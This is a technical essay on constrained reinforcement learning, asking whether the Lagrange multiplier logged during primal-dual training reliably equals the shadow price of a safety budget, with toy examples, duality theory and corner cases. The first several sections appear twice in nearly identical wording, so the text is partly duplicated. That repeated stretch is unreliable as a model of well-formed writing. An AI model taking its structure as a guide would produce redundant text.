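# Reliability of learned Lagrange multipliers as shadow prices of safety

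## The price of a safety budget and the number a training run reports

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so that it collects more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also tracks a second total, called cost, and sets a limit on it. A robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur cost whenever it touches an obstacle. A language model might earn reward for useful answers and incur cost for harmful ones. A common training method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the agent's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The training log records the weight's final value, say 1.4, alongside the reward and the cost.

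In optimisation theory, under conditions that usually look harmless, the weight at the optimum equals the reward lost per unit of tightening the ceiling, for small changes. Economists call this a shadow price. Anyone who sets a safety requirement should want to know how much performance it sacrifices. The training log would contain that information if the weight it records equalled the shadow price, but it is much less clear that it does.

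### The constrained problem and its frontier

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a budget for the total. Write J_R for the expected total reward of a policy, J_C for its expected total cost (both usually discounted, so that later steps count for less), and d for the cost budget, which benchmark papers call the cost limit. The problem is then:

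maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Both totals are averages, so a robot with a budget of 25 contacts per episode still complies if it makes 60 in one episode and none in the next two. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against confusing this kind of training with a hard safety filter, which blocks individual unsafe actions.

The reward–cost frontier v(d) is the best reward attainable under a safety budget d. It never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Its slope at d is the shadow price.

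An artificial example makes this concrete. An agent chooses a single number, an intensity x between 0 and 10. Its reward is 20x − x² and its cost is x. With no budget it would choose x = 10 and earn 100. With a budget d below 10 it does best to use the whole allowance, so x = d and

v(d) = 20d − d²

The slope of this curve is 20 − 2d. At a budget of 4 the reward is 64 and the shadow price is 12. Someone who knows only the price would predict that each unit of budget is worth 12 units of reward, and for small changes the prediction is very good. For larger ones it drifts:

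| New budget (from d = 4) | Change in reward predicted by the price | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | −1.2 | −1.21 |
| 3 | −12 | −13 |
| 5 | +12 | +11 |
| 2 | −24 | −28 |
| 0 | −48 | −64 |
| 10 | +72 | +36 |

The error here is the square of the change in budget, and it always has the same sign. On a frontier that flattens as the budget grows, the shadow price understates the reward lost by tightening the budget and overstates the reward gained by loosening it. For the same reason, multiplying the shadow price by the total reduction in the agent's cost does not give the total reward lost. In the last row, the budget of 4 cuts the agent's cost by 6 units from its unconstrained level, and 6 × 12 = 72, but the agent has lost only 36 units of reward.

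### Why anyone would want the price

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners often set the cost limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task. To judge this, they would need to know the slope of the frontier. Where the frontier is steep, a slightly stricter budget reduces reward substantially, so the person setting it may want to look for a better sensor or algorithm before tightening it further. Where the frontier is flat, a stricter budget barely reduces reward, so there is little reason not to adopt one.

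A shadow price can also serve as a decision rule. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) considers a planner deciding whom to treat with limited money. When only the budget constraint binds, the best rule is to treat everyone whose gain per unit of cost exceeds the multiplier. An engineer with a multiplier for collisions could apply the same rule to any design change that trades off collisions against speed.

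The alternative is to measure the frontier, which takes many training runs. Spoor and colleagues did this for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite of simulated robots. For each task, they fixed the multiplier at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, trained policies at every value with ten random seeds, and plotted return against cost. Each curve therefore required 250 training runs. The whole study, which also compared two ways of updating the multiplier, took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. Reading a single number off a finished run looks very attractive by comparison.

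### The loop that produces the multiplier

The number comes from a reformulation of the constrained problem. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J_R − λJ_C. Each unit of cost lowers this objective by λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes the maximised Lagrangian as small as possible. Its solution, λ*, is called the optimal multiplier.

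In the example, an agent facing charge λ maximises 20x − x² − λx, so it picks x = 10 − λ/2. It picks 10 with no charge, 0 with a charge of 20, and 4, the budget, at λ = 12. The maximised Lagrangian, (20 − λ)²/4 + 4λ, is also smallest at λ = 12, where it equals 64, the best reward within the budget. So λ* = 12, the slope computed above. The two are equal because the agent raises x until one more unit of cost adds only λ to its reward, so a charge that makes it stop at the budget must equal the slope of the frontier there.

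Nobody knows λ* in advance in a realistic task, so training searches for it. The basic loop, known as primal–dual training, alternates two steps:

1. Improve the policy on J_R − λJ_C.
2. Measure J_C and replace λ by max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).

η_λ is the dual learning rate, the amount λ moves per unit of measured violation. The max keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward unsafe behaviour. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same update and lets the user set the starting value and the learning rate. It calls λ a "penalty coefficient" and does not claim that it measures anything.

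In theory, the policy should be fully optimized for the current λ before λ is updated. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that this can be computationally prohibitive and describes the usual shortcut, which is to update the policy and λ in parallel, one step each. Each λ update then uses the cost of a partly trained policy.

### Reading the multiplier as a price

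Many authors interpret the multiplier as a price. Bista tells students that it is "a learned price of constraint violation" which rises when safety cost exceeds the budget and can fall when the policy becomes safely conservative. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, also assigns units to the price. The system has separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens, each with its own multiplier. Under the heading "Practical reading", the paper interprets the multiplier on steps as the gain in exact-match accuracy from allowing one more step on average, and the multiplier on tokens as the gain per additional token.

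The mathematics behind this is sound, but it concerns λ*. The proposition in *CLAUSE* has the star and the condition "under standard regularity". The practical reading that follows drops the star, and so treats the variable that the training loop updates as if it were the solution of an optimisation problem. Bista's description has a similar problem. The slope of the frontier at d does not change during a run, so a quantity that rises and falls with the current violation cannot equal it throughout. "Price" is a reasonable word here for the penalty the agent incurs during training, but that penalty may or may not end up equal to the shadow price.

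Three quantities are in play, then, and they need separate names:

- The shadow price is the slope of v at d. The environment, the reward function, the cost function and the budget fix it, and it exists before anybody trains anything.
- The optimal multiplier λ* solves the dual problem. It too belongs to the problem and would be the same for every algorithm. It equals the shadow price where v is concave (its slope never increases as the budget grows) and has a single slope at d.
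- The training multiplier λ_k is the value the algorithm holds after update k. It belongs to one run, and it depends on the starting value, the learning rate, the number of updates and the quality of the policy at each of them.

The toy agent shows how far the last can be from the other two even when everything works. Start at λ = 0 with η_λ = 0.5, and let the agent respond perfectly to each charge. It first picks x = 10, six units over budget, so λ becomes 3. Then it picks 8.5, and λ becomes 5.25. After the third update the log reads 6.94. The shadow price at the budget of 4 was 12 the whole time. Curiously, 6.94 is still a correct price for something: at that charge the agent picks an intensity of about 6.53, and the slope of the frontier at 6.53 is 6.94. The log holds the right price for a budget nobody set. (Real runs can also overshoot and oscillate, in which case even the direction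 of the error changes from one update to the next.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows the same separation in two small problems that can be solved exactly. In one, an agent decides whether to keep or replace an engine, with a budget on how often it can replace it. Linear programming gives an optimal multiplier λ* of 6.0909. Solving again with the budget shifted slightly up and down gives a slope of return with respect to the budget of 6.0909, so λ* matches the shadow price to every printed digit. An extra 0.01 of replacement allowance is worth about 0.061 in return.

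In the other problem, which includes a training run, a factory chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. The reward is profit, and the budget limits discounted CO₂ emissions to 31.35 tons. The exact λ* is 1.20. In the survey, training used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with the basic multiplier update. Over ten random seeds, the multiplier climbed from zero and settled at 1.40, about 17% too high, while average emissions were 28.44 tons, somewhat below the budget. An error of 17% is not terrible for a learned quantity. I think the standard error across seeds, which rounds to 0.00, is more worrying.

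## The price of a safety budget and the number a training run reports

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so that it collects more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also tracks a second total, called cost, and puts a ceiling on it. A robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur cost for touching obstacles, and a language model might earn reward for useful answers and incur cost for harmful ones. A common training method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The method raises the weight while the cost is above the ceiling and lowers it while the cost is below. The training log records the weight's final value, say 1.4, alongside the reward and the cost.

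In optimisation theory, the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum equals the reward lost per unit of tightening in the safety budget, for small changes and under conditions that usually look harmless. Economists call this a shadow price. The training log therefore already appears to show how much performance is lost to a safety requirement, which anyone setting one should want to know. It is much less clear, however, that the logged value equals the shadow price.

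### The constrained problem and its frontier

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a budget for the total. Write J_R for the expected total reward of a policy, J_C for its expected total cost (both usually discounted, so that later steps count for less), and d for the cost budget, which benchmark papers call the cost limit. The problem is then:

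maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Both totals are averages, so a robot with a budget of 25 contacts per episode can make 60 in one episode and none in the next two and still comply. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against confusing this kind of training with a hard safety filter, which blocks individual unsafe actions.

The reward–cost frontier v(d) is the best reward attainable under a safety budget d. It never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Its slope at d is the shadow price.

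An artificial example makes this concrete. An agent chooses a single number, an intensity x between 0 and 10. Its reward is 20x − x² and its cost is x. With no budget it would choose x = 10 and earn 100. With a budget d below 10 it does best to use the whole allowance, so x = d and

v(d) = 20d − d²

The slope of this curve is 20 − 2d. At a budget of 4 the reward is 64 and the shadow price is 12. Someone who knows only the price would predict that each unit of budget is worth 12 units of reward, and for small changes the prediction is very good. For larger ones it drifts:

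| New budget (from d = 4) | Change in reward predicted by the price | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | −1.2 | −1.21 |
| 3 | −12 | −13 |
| 5 | +12 | +11 |
| 2 | −24 | −28 |
| 0 | −48 | −64 |
| 10 | +72 | +36 |

The error here is the square of the change in budget, so it always has the same sign. On a frontier that flattens as the budget grows, the shadow price understates the reward lost by tightening the budget and overstates the reward gained by loosening it. Multiplying the shadow price by the total reduction in the agent's cost also does not give the total reward lost. In the bottom row, the budget of 4 cuts the agent's cost by 6 units from its unconstrained level, and 6 × 12 = 72, but the agent loses only 36 units of reward.

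### Why anyone would want the price

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners often set the cost limit to an arbitrary value without considering how restrictive it is for the task. To judge that, they would need to know the slope of the frontier. Where the frontier is steep, a slightly stricter budget reduces reward a lot, and the person setting it may want to look for a better sensor or algorithm before tightening it further. Where the frontier is flat, a stricter budget sacrifices almost no reward, so there is little reason not to adopt one.

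A price can also be used to make decisions. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) is about a planner deciding whom to treat with limited money. When only the budget constraint binds, the planner does best by treating everyone whose gain per unit of cost exceeds the multiplier. An engineer with a multiplier for collisions could use the same rule to judge a design change that trades collisions for speed.

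The obvious alternative is to measure the frontier, but this takes a lot of computation. Spoor and colleagues did it for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite of simulated robots. For each task, they fixed the multiplier at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, trained policies at every value with ten random seeds, and plotted return against cost, so each curve took 250 training runs. The whole study, which also compared two ways of updating the multiplier, took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. Reading a single number from a finished run looks very attractive by comparison.

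### The loop that produces the multiplier

The number comes from a reformulation of the constrained problem. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises J_R − λJ_C. Each unit of cost lowers this objective by λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes the maximised Lagrangian as small as possible. The solution, λ*, is called the optimal multiplier.

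In the example, an agent facing charge λ maximises 20x − x² − λx by picking x = 10 − λ/2. With no charge it picks 10, with a charge of 20 it picks 0, and at λ = 12 it picks 4, the budget. The maximised Lagrangian, (20 − λ)²/4 + 4λ, has its minimum at the same λ, where it equals 64, the best reward within the budget. So λ* = 12, the slope found earlier. An agent charged λ per unit of cost keeps adding cost until one more unit adds only λ to its reward, so a charge that makes it stop at the budget must equal the slope of the frontier there.

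Nobody knows λ* in advance in a realistic task, so training searches for it. The basic loop, known as primal–dual training, alternates two steps:

1. Improve the policy on J_R − λJ_C.
2. Measure J_C and replace λ by max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).

The dual learning rate η_λ is how much λ changes per unit of measured violation. The max keeps λ from going negative, which would turn the penalty into a reward for unsafe behaviour. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, calls λ a "penalty coefficient", which implies less than "price". It gives the same update and leaves the starting value and the learning rate to the user.

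In theory, the policy step should finish before each update to λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), a theoretical paper on solving constrained problems through their duals, points out that this can take too much computation and describes a common shortcut of updating the policy and the multiplier in parallel, one step each. Each update to λ then uses the cost of a partly trained policy.

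### Reading the multiplier as a price

Practitioners read the multiplier as a price. Bista tells students that it is "a learned price of constraint violation", which rises when safety cost exceeds the budget and can fall when the policy becomes safely conservative. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph. The system has separate budgets and multipliers for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens. The paper interprets the step multiplier as the gain in exact-match accuracy from allowing one more step on average, and the token multiplier as the gain per additional token.

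The mathematics behind this is standard, but the proposition in *CLAUSE* is about λ* and holds "under standard regularity". The practical reading that follows drops the star, so it refers to the variable that the training loop updates rather than the solution of the optimisation problem. Bista's description has a similar problem. The slope of the frontier at d is fixed during a run, so a quantity that rises and falls with the current violation cannot equal it throughout. It is reasonable to call the multiplier a "price" during training, but whether it ends up equal to the shadow price is a separate question.

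So three quantities need separate names:

- The shadow price is the slope of v at d. The environment, the reward function, the cost function and the budget fix it, and it exists before anybody trains anything.
- The optimal multiplier λ* solves the dual problem. It too belongs to the problem and does not depend on the algorithm. It equals the shadow price where v is concave (its slope never increases as the budget grows) and has a single slope at d.
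- The training multiplier λ_k is the value the algorithm holds after update k. It belongs to one run, and it depends on the starting value, the learning rate, the number of updates and the quality of the policy at each of them.

Even when everything works, λ_k can be a long way from the shadow price. Start the toy agent at λ = 0 with η_λ = 0.5, and let it respond perfectly to each charge. It first picks x = 10, six units over budget, so λ becomes 3. Then it picks 8.5, and λ becomes 5.25. After the third update the log reads 6.94. The shadow price at the budget of 4 was 12 the whole time. Curiously, 6.94 is still a correct price for something: at that charge the agent picks an intensity of about 6.53, and the slope of the frontier at 6.53 is 6.94. The log holds the right price for a budget nobody set. (Real runs can also overshoot and oscillate, in which case even the direction of the error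 changes during the run.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes two small problems with exact answers to compare against. In one, an agent chooses whether to keep or replace an engine, with a budget on how often it can replace it. Solving the problem exactly with linear programming gives an optimal multiplier, λ*, of 6.0909. Solving it again with the budget shifted slightly up and down gives a slope, the shadow price, that matches λ* to every printed digit. An extra 0.01 of replacement allowance therefore raises the return by about 0.061.

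The survey's other problem, which includes a training run, is about a factory that chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. The reward is profit, the cost is tons of CO₂, and the budget is 31.35 discounted tons. The exact λ* is 1.20. The survey trained the factory's policy with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and the basic multiplier update. Over ten random seeds, the multiplier climbed from zero and settled at 1.40, about 17% too high, while average emissions were 28.44, somewhat below the budget. An error of 17% is not terrible for a learned quantity. The standard error across seeds is more worrying, because it rounds to 0.00. All ten runs settled on practically the same wrong number, and someone without the exact solution would probably have taken that agreement as a good sign.

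### What the price leaves out

Even if the logged number were exactly right, it would only be a rate of exchange between a reward and a cost as somebody defined them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of an objective in dollars and a resource in kilowatts, which makes the multiplier a number of dollars per kilowatt. The multiplier doesn't measure the harm that a unit of cost does. In the toy example, x could count scuffed walls or injured people, and λ* would be 12 either way. The factory's 1.20 is the profit forgone per ton of CO₂, and the problem leaves out the damage that a ton does to the climate. To judge whether the budget is sensible, someone would have to estimate that damage separately and compare it with the 1.20.

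A shadow price of zero needs the same careful interpretation. With a budget of 12, the toy agent still picks 10, so the multiplier is 0. This means only that a little more budget would bring no extra reward; if x counts injuries, they are as bad as before.

The multiplier also prices the cost as measured, which can differ from the actual cost. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a model that answers requests containing images, with separate 10% budgets for harmful help and for refusals of legitimate requests. An automatic scorer estimated both rates. It put the average refusal probability on legitimate requests at 0.18, while a separate judge model's labels gave a rate of 0.02. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0 because measured refusals were over budget, even though actual refusals were far under it. After Han corrected the scorer's average level, the multiplier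 stayed near zero. Reading the earlier multiplier as the price of avoiding over-refusal would therefore have greatly overstated that price.

The multiplier also depends on how the reward function is scaled. Doubling the toy agent's reward to 40x − 2x² doubles λ* at a budget of 4 from 12 to 24, although the agent still picks x = 4 and is exactly as safe as before. A multiplier of 24 on one task and 12 on another is therefore not evidence that safety requires giving up more on the first.

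Scale is the easier problem because one can divide it out. Suppose instead that the designer had already written a penalty of 5 per unit of x into the reward, making it 15x − x². The optimal multiplier at the same budget drops to 7. Tightening the budget still sacrifices as much of the original reward, but the multiplier no longer includes the part covered by the penalty. Han's base reward has the same effect on harmful requests. It is one minus the scorer's probability of harm, so it falls as harm rises, even before the multiplier is applied. In the runs without the correction, a harm multiplier of 2 means that each unit of measured harm lowers the policy's total reward by 3 units, only 2 of which appear in the log.

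## When the optimal multiplier equals the marginal loss of reward

The argument for interpreting λ* as a shadow price depends on strong duality. A constrained problem has strong duality if its dual optimum, the smallest value of the maximised Lagrangian, equals v(d). In the toy example both were 64. In general the dual optimum is at least v(d), and the difference is the duality gap.

### An inequality for every budget

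Suppose strong duality holds at budget d. Take any other budget d′, tighter or looser, and any policy π that complies with it.

1. By strong duality, v(d) is the largest value of J_R − λ*(J_C − d) over all policies.
2. Since π is one of those policies, v(d) ≥ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d).
3. Since J_C(π) ≤ d′ and λ* is not negative, v(d) ≥ J_R(π) − λ*(d′ − d).

The last line holds for every policy that complies with d′, including the best one, whose reward is v(d′). Rearranging gives

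v(d′) ≤ v(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this on the way to a bound on constraint violations. Tightening the budget therefore loses at least λ* of reward per unit, and loosening it gains at most λ* per unit. This holds for changes of any size, so an engineer who has the exact λ* knows the least that a much stricter budget would sacrifice, though not the most. (A multiplier that is only approximately optimal gives a weaker inequality.)

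The slope of v is therefore at least λ* just below d and at most λ* just above d. If v has a single slope at d, λ* equals that slope.

### Why the frontier of a CMDP is concave

Strong duality is not obvious here because textbook duality theorems usually assume a concave objective and a convex feasible set. Ding and colleagues construct a small CMDP in which the reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters and the parameters of the compliant policies do not form a convex set.

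The way around this is to describe a policy by where it goes and what it does there. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the total cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. With finitely many states and actions, the constraints that make ρ a possible occupancy measure are also linear, because they only require visits entering and leaving each state to balance. A CMDP can therefore be written as a linear program. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* develops this formulation, and most later proofs cite it.

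The function v is concave because policies can be mixed. Suppose a fair coin toss before each episode decides whether to run the best policy for budget d₁ or the best policy for budget d₂. The expected cost is then at most halfway between the two budgets, and the expected reward is exactly halfway between v(d₁) and v(d₂). The best policy for the halfway budget earns at least that much reward. Biased coins extend the argument to every other budget between d₁ and d₂, so v never falls below the line segment joining two of its points. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, an ordinary policy that randomises its actions in each state can achieve the same expected reward and cost without the coin toss.

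*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* turns this into a theorem that also covers continuous states and actions. It assumes that:

- the policy may be any probability distribution over actions in each state;
- the reward and the cost per step are bounded;
- at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget, which is known as Slater's condition.

Under these assumptions, the duality gap is zero for discounted totals. For long-run averages, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) relies on a similar result by Yu and colleagues, which covers environments where the agent can travel between all states except those it eventually leaves for good.

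Neural networks do not represent every distribution, so the theorem has a second part for parametrised policies. Suppose that for any policy there are parameters whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. With one constraint, the optimum of the parametrised dual problem then lies below v(d) by at most

(B_R + λ_ε B_C) · ε / (1 − γ)

where B_R and B_C are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a budget tightened by B_C ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, both bounds equal to 1 and λ_ε = 6, the error is at most 7, on a scale where the return cannot exceed 100.

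The theorem bounds the error in value, but a price is the slope of value with respect to the budget. If the value may be up to 7 too low at each of two budgets 10 units apart, the slope between them may be wrong by as much as 0.7. If the budgets are one unit apart, the slope may be wrong by as much as 7, which is more than the multiplier itself.

It is also doubtful that ε is small in practice. The same paper acknowledges that commonly used networks generally output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A robot in front of a pillar could avoid it by steering left or right, but a normal distribution centred between those options would steer it into the pillar. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) states that strong duality does not hold in general for the parametrised problem.

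*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* describes a small experiment in which an agent on a grid had to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the experimenters grouped neighbouring cells, so that the policy had to treat them alike, the duality gap grew with the size of the groups. With very coarse groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy. By contrast, Ding and colleagues note that a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every state and action can come arbitrarily close to any stationary policy, so strong duality still holds for this type of policy.

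### A frontier with corners

A concave frontier can have corners, where λ* is not unique. Suppose a warehouse robot has three policies. Standing still has cost 0 and reward 0, the slow route has cost 10 and reward 60, and the fast route has cost 30 and reward 100. The robot may choose among them at random before each episode. Its frontier rises by 6 per unit of budget up to d = 10, then by 2 per unit up to d = 30, and is flat after that.

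| Budget d | v(d) | Reward lost by tightening one unit | Reward gained by loosening one unit | Optimal multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 2 | any value from 2 to 6 |
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 100 | 2 | 0 | any value from 0 to 2 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At d = 10, the maximised Lagrangian is the largest of three numbers: 10λ from standing still, 60 from the slow route and 100 − 20λ from the fast one. This maximum is 60 when λ is between 2 and 6 and higher otherwise, so every λ from 2 to 6 solves the dual problem. A multiplier of 4 satisfies the inequality in both directions, since tightening loses 6 (at least 4) and loosening gains 2 (at most 4), but it equals neither the loss nor the gain. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) proves the general result, that any slope between the left and right derivatives can serve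 as a multiplier, for a problem whose constraint is a required level of confidence.

A corner therefore has two shadow prices. The largest optimal multiplier is the marginal loss of reward from tightening the budget, and the smallest is the marginal gain from loosening it. A training log contains only one multiplier, which at a corner can depend on the settings of the run. Suppose the robot always chooses the best route for the current λ, starting from λ = 0 with a budget of 10. With a dual learning rate of 0.06, it takes the fast route twice, which raises λ to 1.2 and then to 2.4. It then switches to the slow route and meets the budget exactly, so λ stops changing. With a learning rate of 0.25, λ rises to 5 on the first update and stays there. Both runs end with the best policy and an optimal multiplier.

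Averaging measurements of the frontier from both sides does not resolve the ambiguity. Budgets of 9 and 11 give rewards of 54 and 62, so the slope between them is 4.

Operations researchers call this problem primal degeneracy. In a linear program, the simplex method describes a corner solution by a basis, a list of variables that may be non-zero, with as many entries as there are equations. The robot's program has two equations, which require the probabilities to add up to one and the cost to equal the budget. At d = 20 the solution is half slow route and half fast route, so those two probabilities form the basis. At d = 10 the slow route has probability one, so the basis has a spare place. Filling it with standing still gives a price of 6, and filling it with the fast route gives a price of 2. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* describes primal degeneracy as a single vertex corresponding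 to several bases. A simplex solver returns the price for whichever basis it stops at.

Two results from that literature help determine when the reported number is reliable. *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* (2020) cites a theorem by Tijssen and Sierksma that a non-degenerate optimal solution guarantees unique dual prices. At a degenerate optimum, according to *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023), the usual price formula still works for any change that leaves the chosen basis optimal. The right price for the robot therefore depends on whether the budget tightens, which leaves the basis with standing still optimal, or loosens, which leaves the basis with the fast route optimal.

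A real budget could land exactly on a corner, because people do not choose budgets at random. A manager might well measure the cost of the slow route, which everybody already accepts, and make that the limit. A budget drawn at random would miss the robot's corners. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) points out that degeneracy has probability zero when the constraint limits are generic continuous numbers, although shortest-path and combinatorial problems generally have it. Budgets near a corner are also a problem, because the price is 6 at a budget of 9.9 and 2 at 10.1, so a small error in measured cost can change the apparent price threefold.

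### How large the multiplier can be

The sensitivity inequality also puts a ceiling on λ*. Suppose a known safe policy has cost d − ξ, so that it leaves a margin of ξ. Its reward is at most v(d − ξ), which is at most v(d) − λ*ξ. Hence

λ* ≤ (v(d) − reward of the safe policy) / ξ

Ding and colleagues prove this Slater bound directly from the dual function. For the robot at d = 10, standing still leaves a margin of 10 and sacrifices 60, so λ* is at most 6, which is the top of the range. At d = 20, a safe policy that performs well gives a much tighter bound than one that does nothing. Standing still gives a bound of 4, while the slow route gives (80 − 60)/10 = 2, the exact shadow price.

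If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1/(1 − γ), so λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ), a bound that doesn't require knowing v. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* uses this bound to choose a cap on the multiplier during training. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1, the cap is 100, which may help an algorithm but leaves a wide range of possible prices. For several constraints, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the sum of the multipliers by one over the margin when returns lie between 0 and 1.

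Costs are usually non-negative, so no policy can keep its cost strictly below a budget of zero. For the robot at d = 0, every multiplier of 6 or more is optimal. The standard update also can't lower λ, because measured cost minus zero is never negative. A run could therefore log a multiplier of 50 when the true shadow price of loosening the budget is 6.

### Policies that cannot randomise

Concavity came from mixing policies, which is not an option in many applications. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, note that random actions are often unacceptable in safety-critical systems. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) makes the same point about medical decisions.

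If the warehouse robot must commit to one of its three policies, its frontier becomes a step function. The reward is 0 for budgets below 10, 60 from 10 up to 30, and 100 from 30 onwards. At d = 20 the marginal reward is zero in both directions. The dual problem is unchanged, because J_R − λJ_C has the same maximum over the three policies as over all their mixtures, so it still gives λ* = 2 and a value of 80. The multiplier is now the slope of the concave hull, the lowest concave curve on or above the frontier, and the duality gap is 80 − 60 = 20.

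The inequality fails along with strong duality. With λ* = 2, loosening the budget from 20 to 30 should increase reward by at most 20, but it increases it by 40. Tightening the budget from 20 to 10 should reduce reward by at least 20, but it doesn't reduce it at all. Someone using λ* to decide whether to tighten the budget would therefore reject a safety improvement that loses no reward.

Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, studies this problem in software that orders medical tests. The deployed system must stay within its budget for every patient and cannot randomise. Its multiplier comes from a relaxed problem that allows randomising and only requires staying within the budget on average. Bingham shows that, when the tests are chosen in advance, the difference in value between the two problems is at most λ*(c₂ − c₁), where c₁ and c₂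 are the costs at the corners of the hull on either side of the budget. For the robot at d = 20, this bound is 2 × (30 − 10) = 40, while the actual gap is 20. The gap is zero when the budget equals the cost at a corner. Even then, the multiplier can be misleading. At d = 10, the robot loses all 60 units of reward if the budget drops at all.

Some deterministic policies are also not optimal for any multiplier. If the robot had a fourth policy with cost 20 and reward 70, that policy would be the best single choice at d = 20, but it would lie below the line from the slow route to the fast one. It would beat the slow route only when λ is below 1 and the fast route only when λ is above 3, so no λ would select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) claims more generally that maximising weighted sums of objectives finds every efficient trade-off when policies may randomise, but can miss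 some when policies must be deterministic. The policies it does find, those optimal for some weight, form what *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the convex hull.

Rozada and colleagues identify an important exception in continuous environments where no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In these environments, deterministic policies attain the same combinations of reward and cost as randomised ones, and the duality gap is zero. A deterministic policy can use randomness in the state instead of making random choices. For instance, a robot could take the fast route whenever the seventh decimal of its starting position is even. They consider the assumption mild for physical systems, which usually have random disturbances. However, a simulator violates it if the current state and action fully determine the next state.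 In finite problems, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete.

Mixing can fail in less visible ways too:

- In a robust CMDP the agent must satisfy its budget under the worst of several possible transition models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that such problems may have a positive duality gap. The occupancy argument breaks down because a policy that reproduces a mixture under one transition model need not do so under another.
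- In a team of cooperating agents, each one may have to randomise on its own, with no shared coin. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) cites a hardness analysis by Chen and colleagues which found that the set of feasible policies is then not convex, so that a duality gap may keep primal–dual training from the optimum or from converging at all.

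### Several budgets at once

With several constraints, the inequality has one term for each, and strong duality still holds under Slater's condition. However, *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) notes that the optimal multipliers are not necessarily unique. They can be non-unique even on a stretch of the frontier that looks straight.

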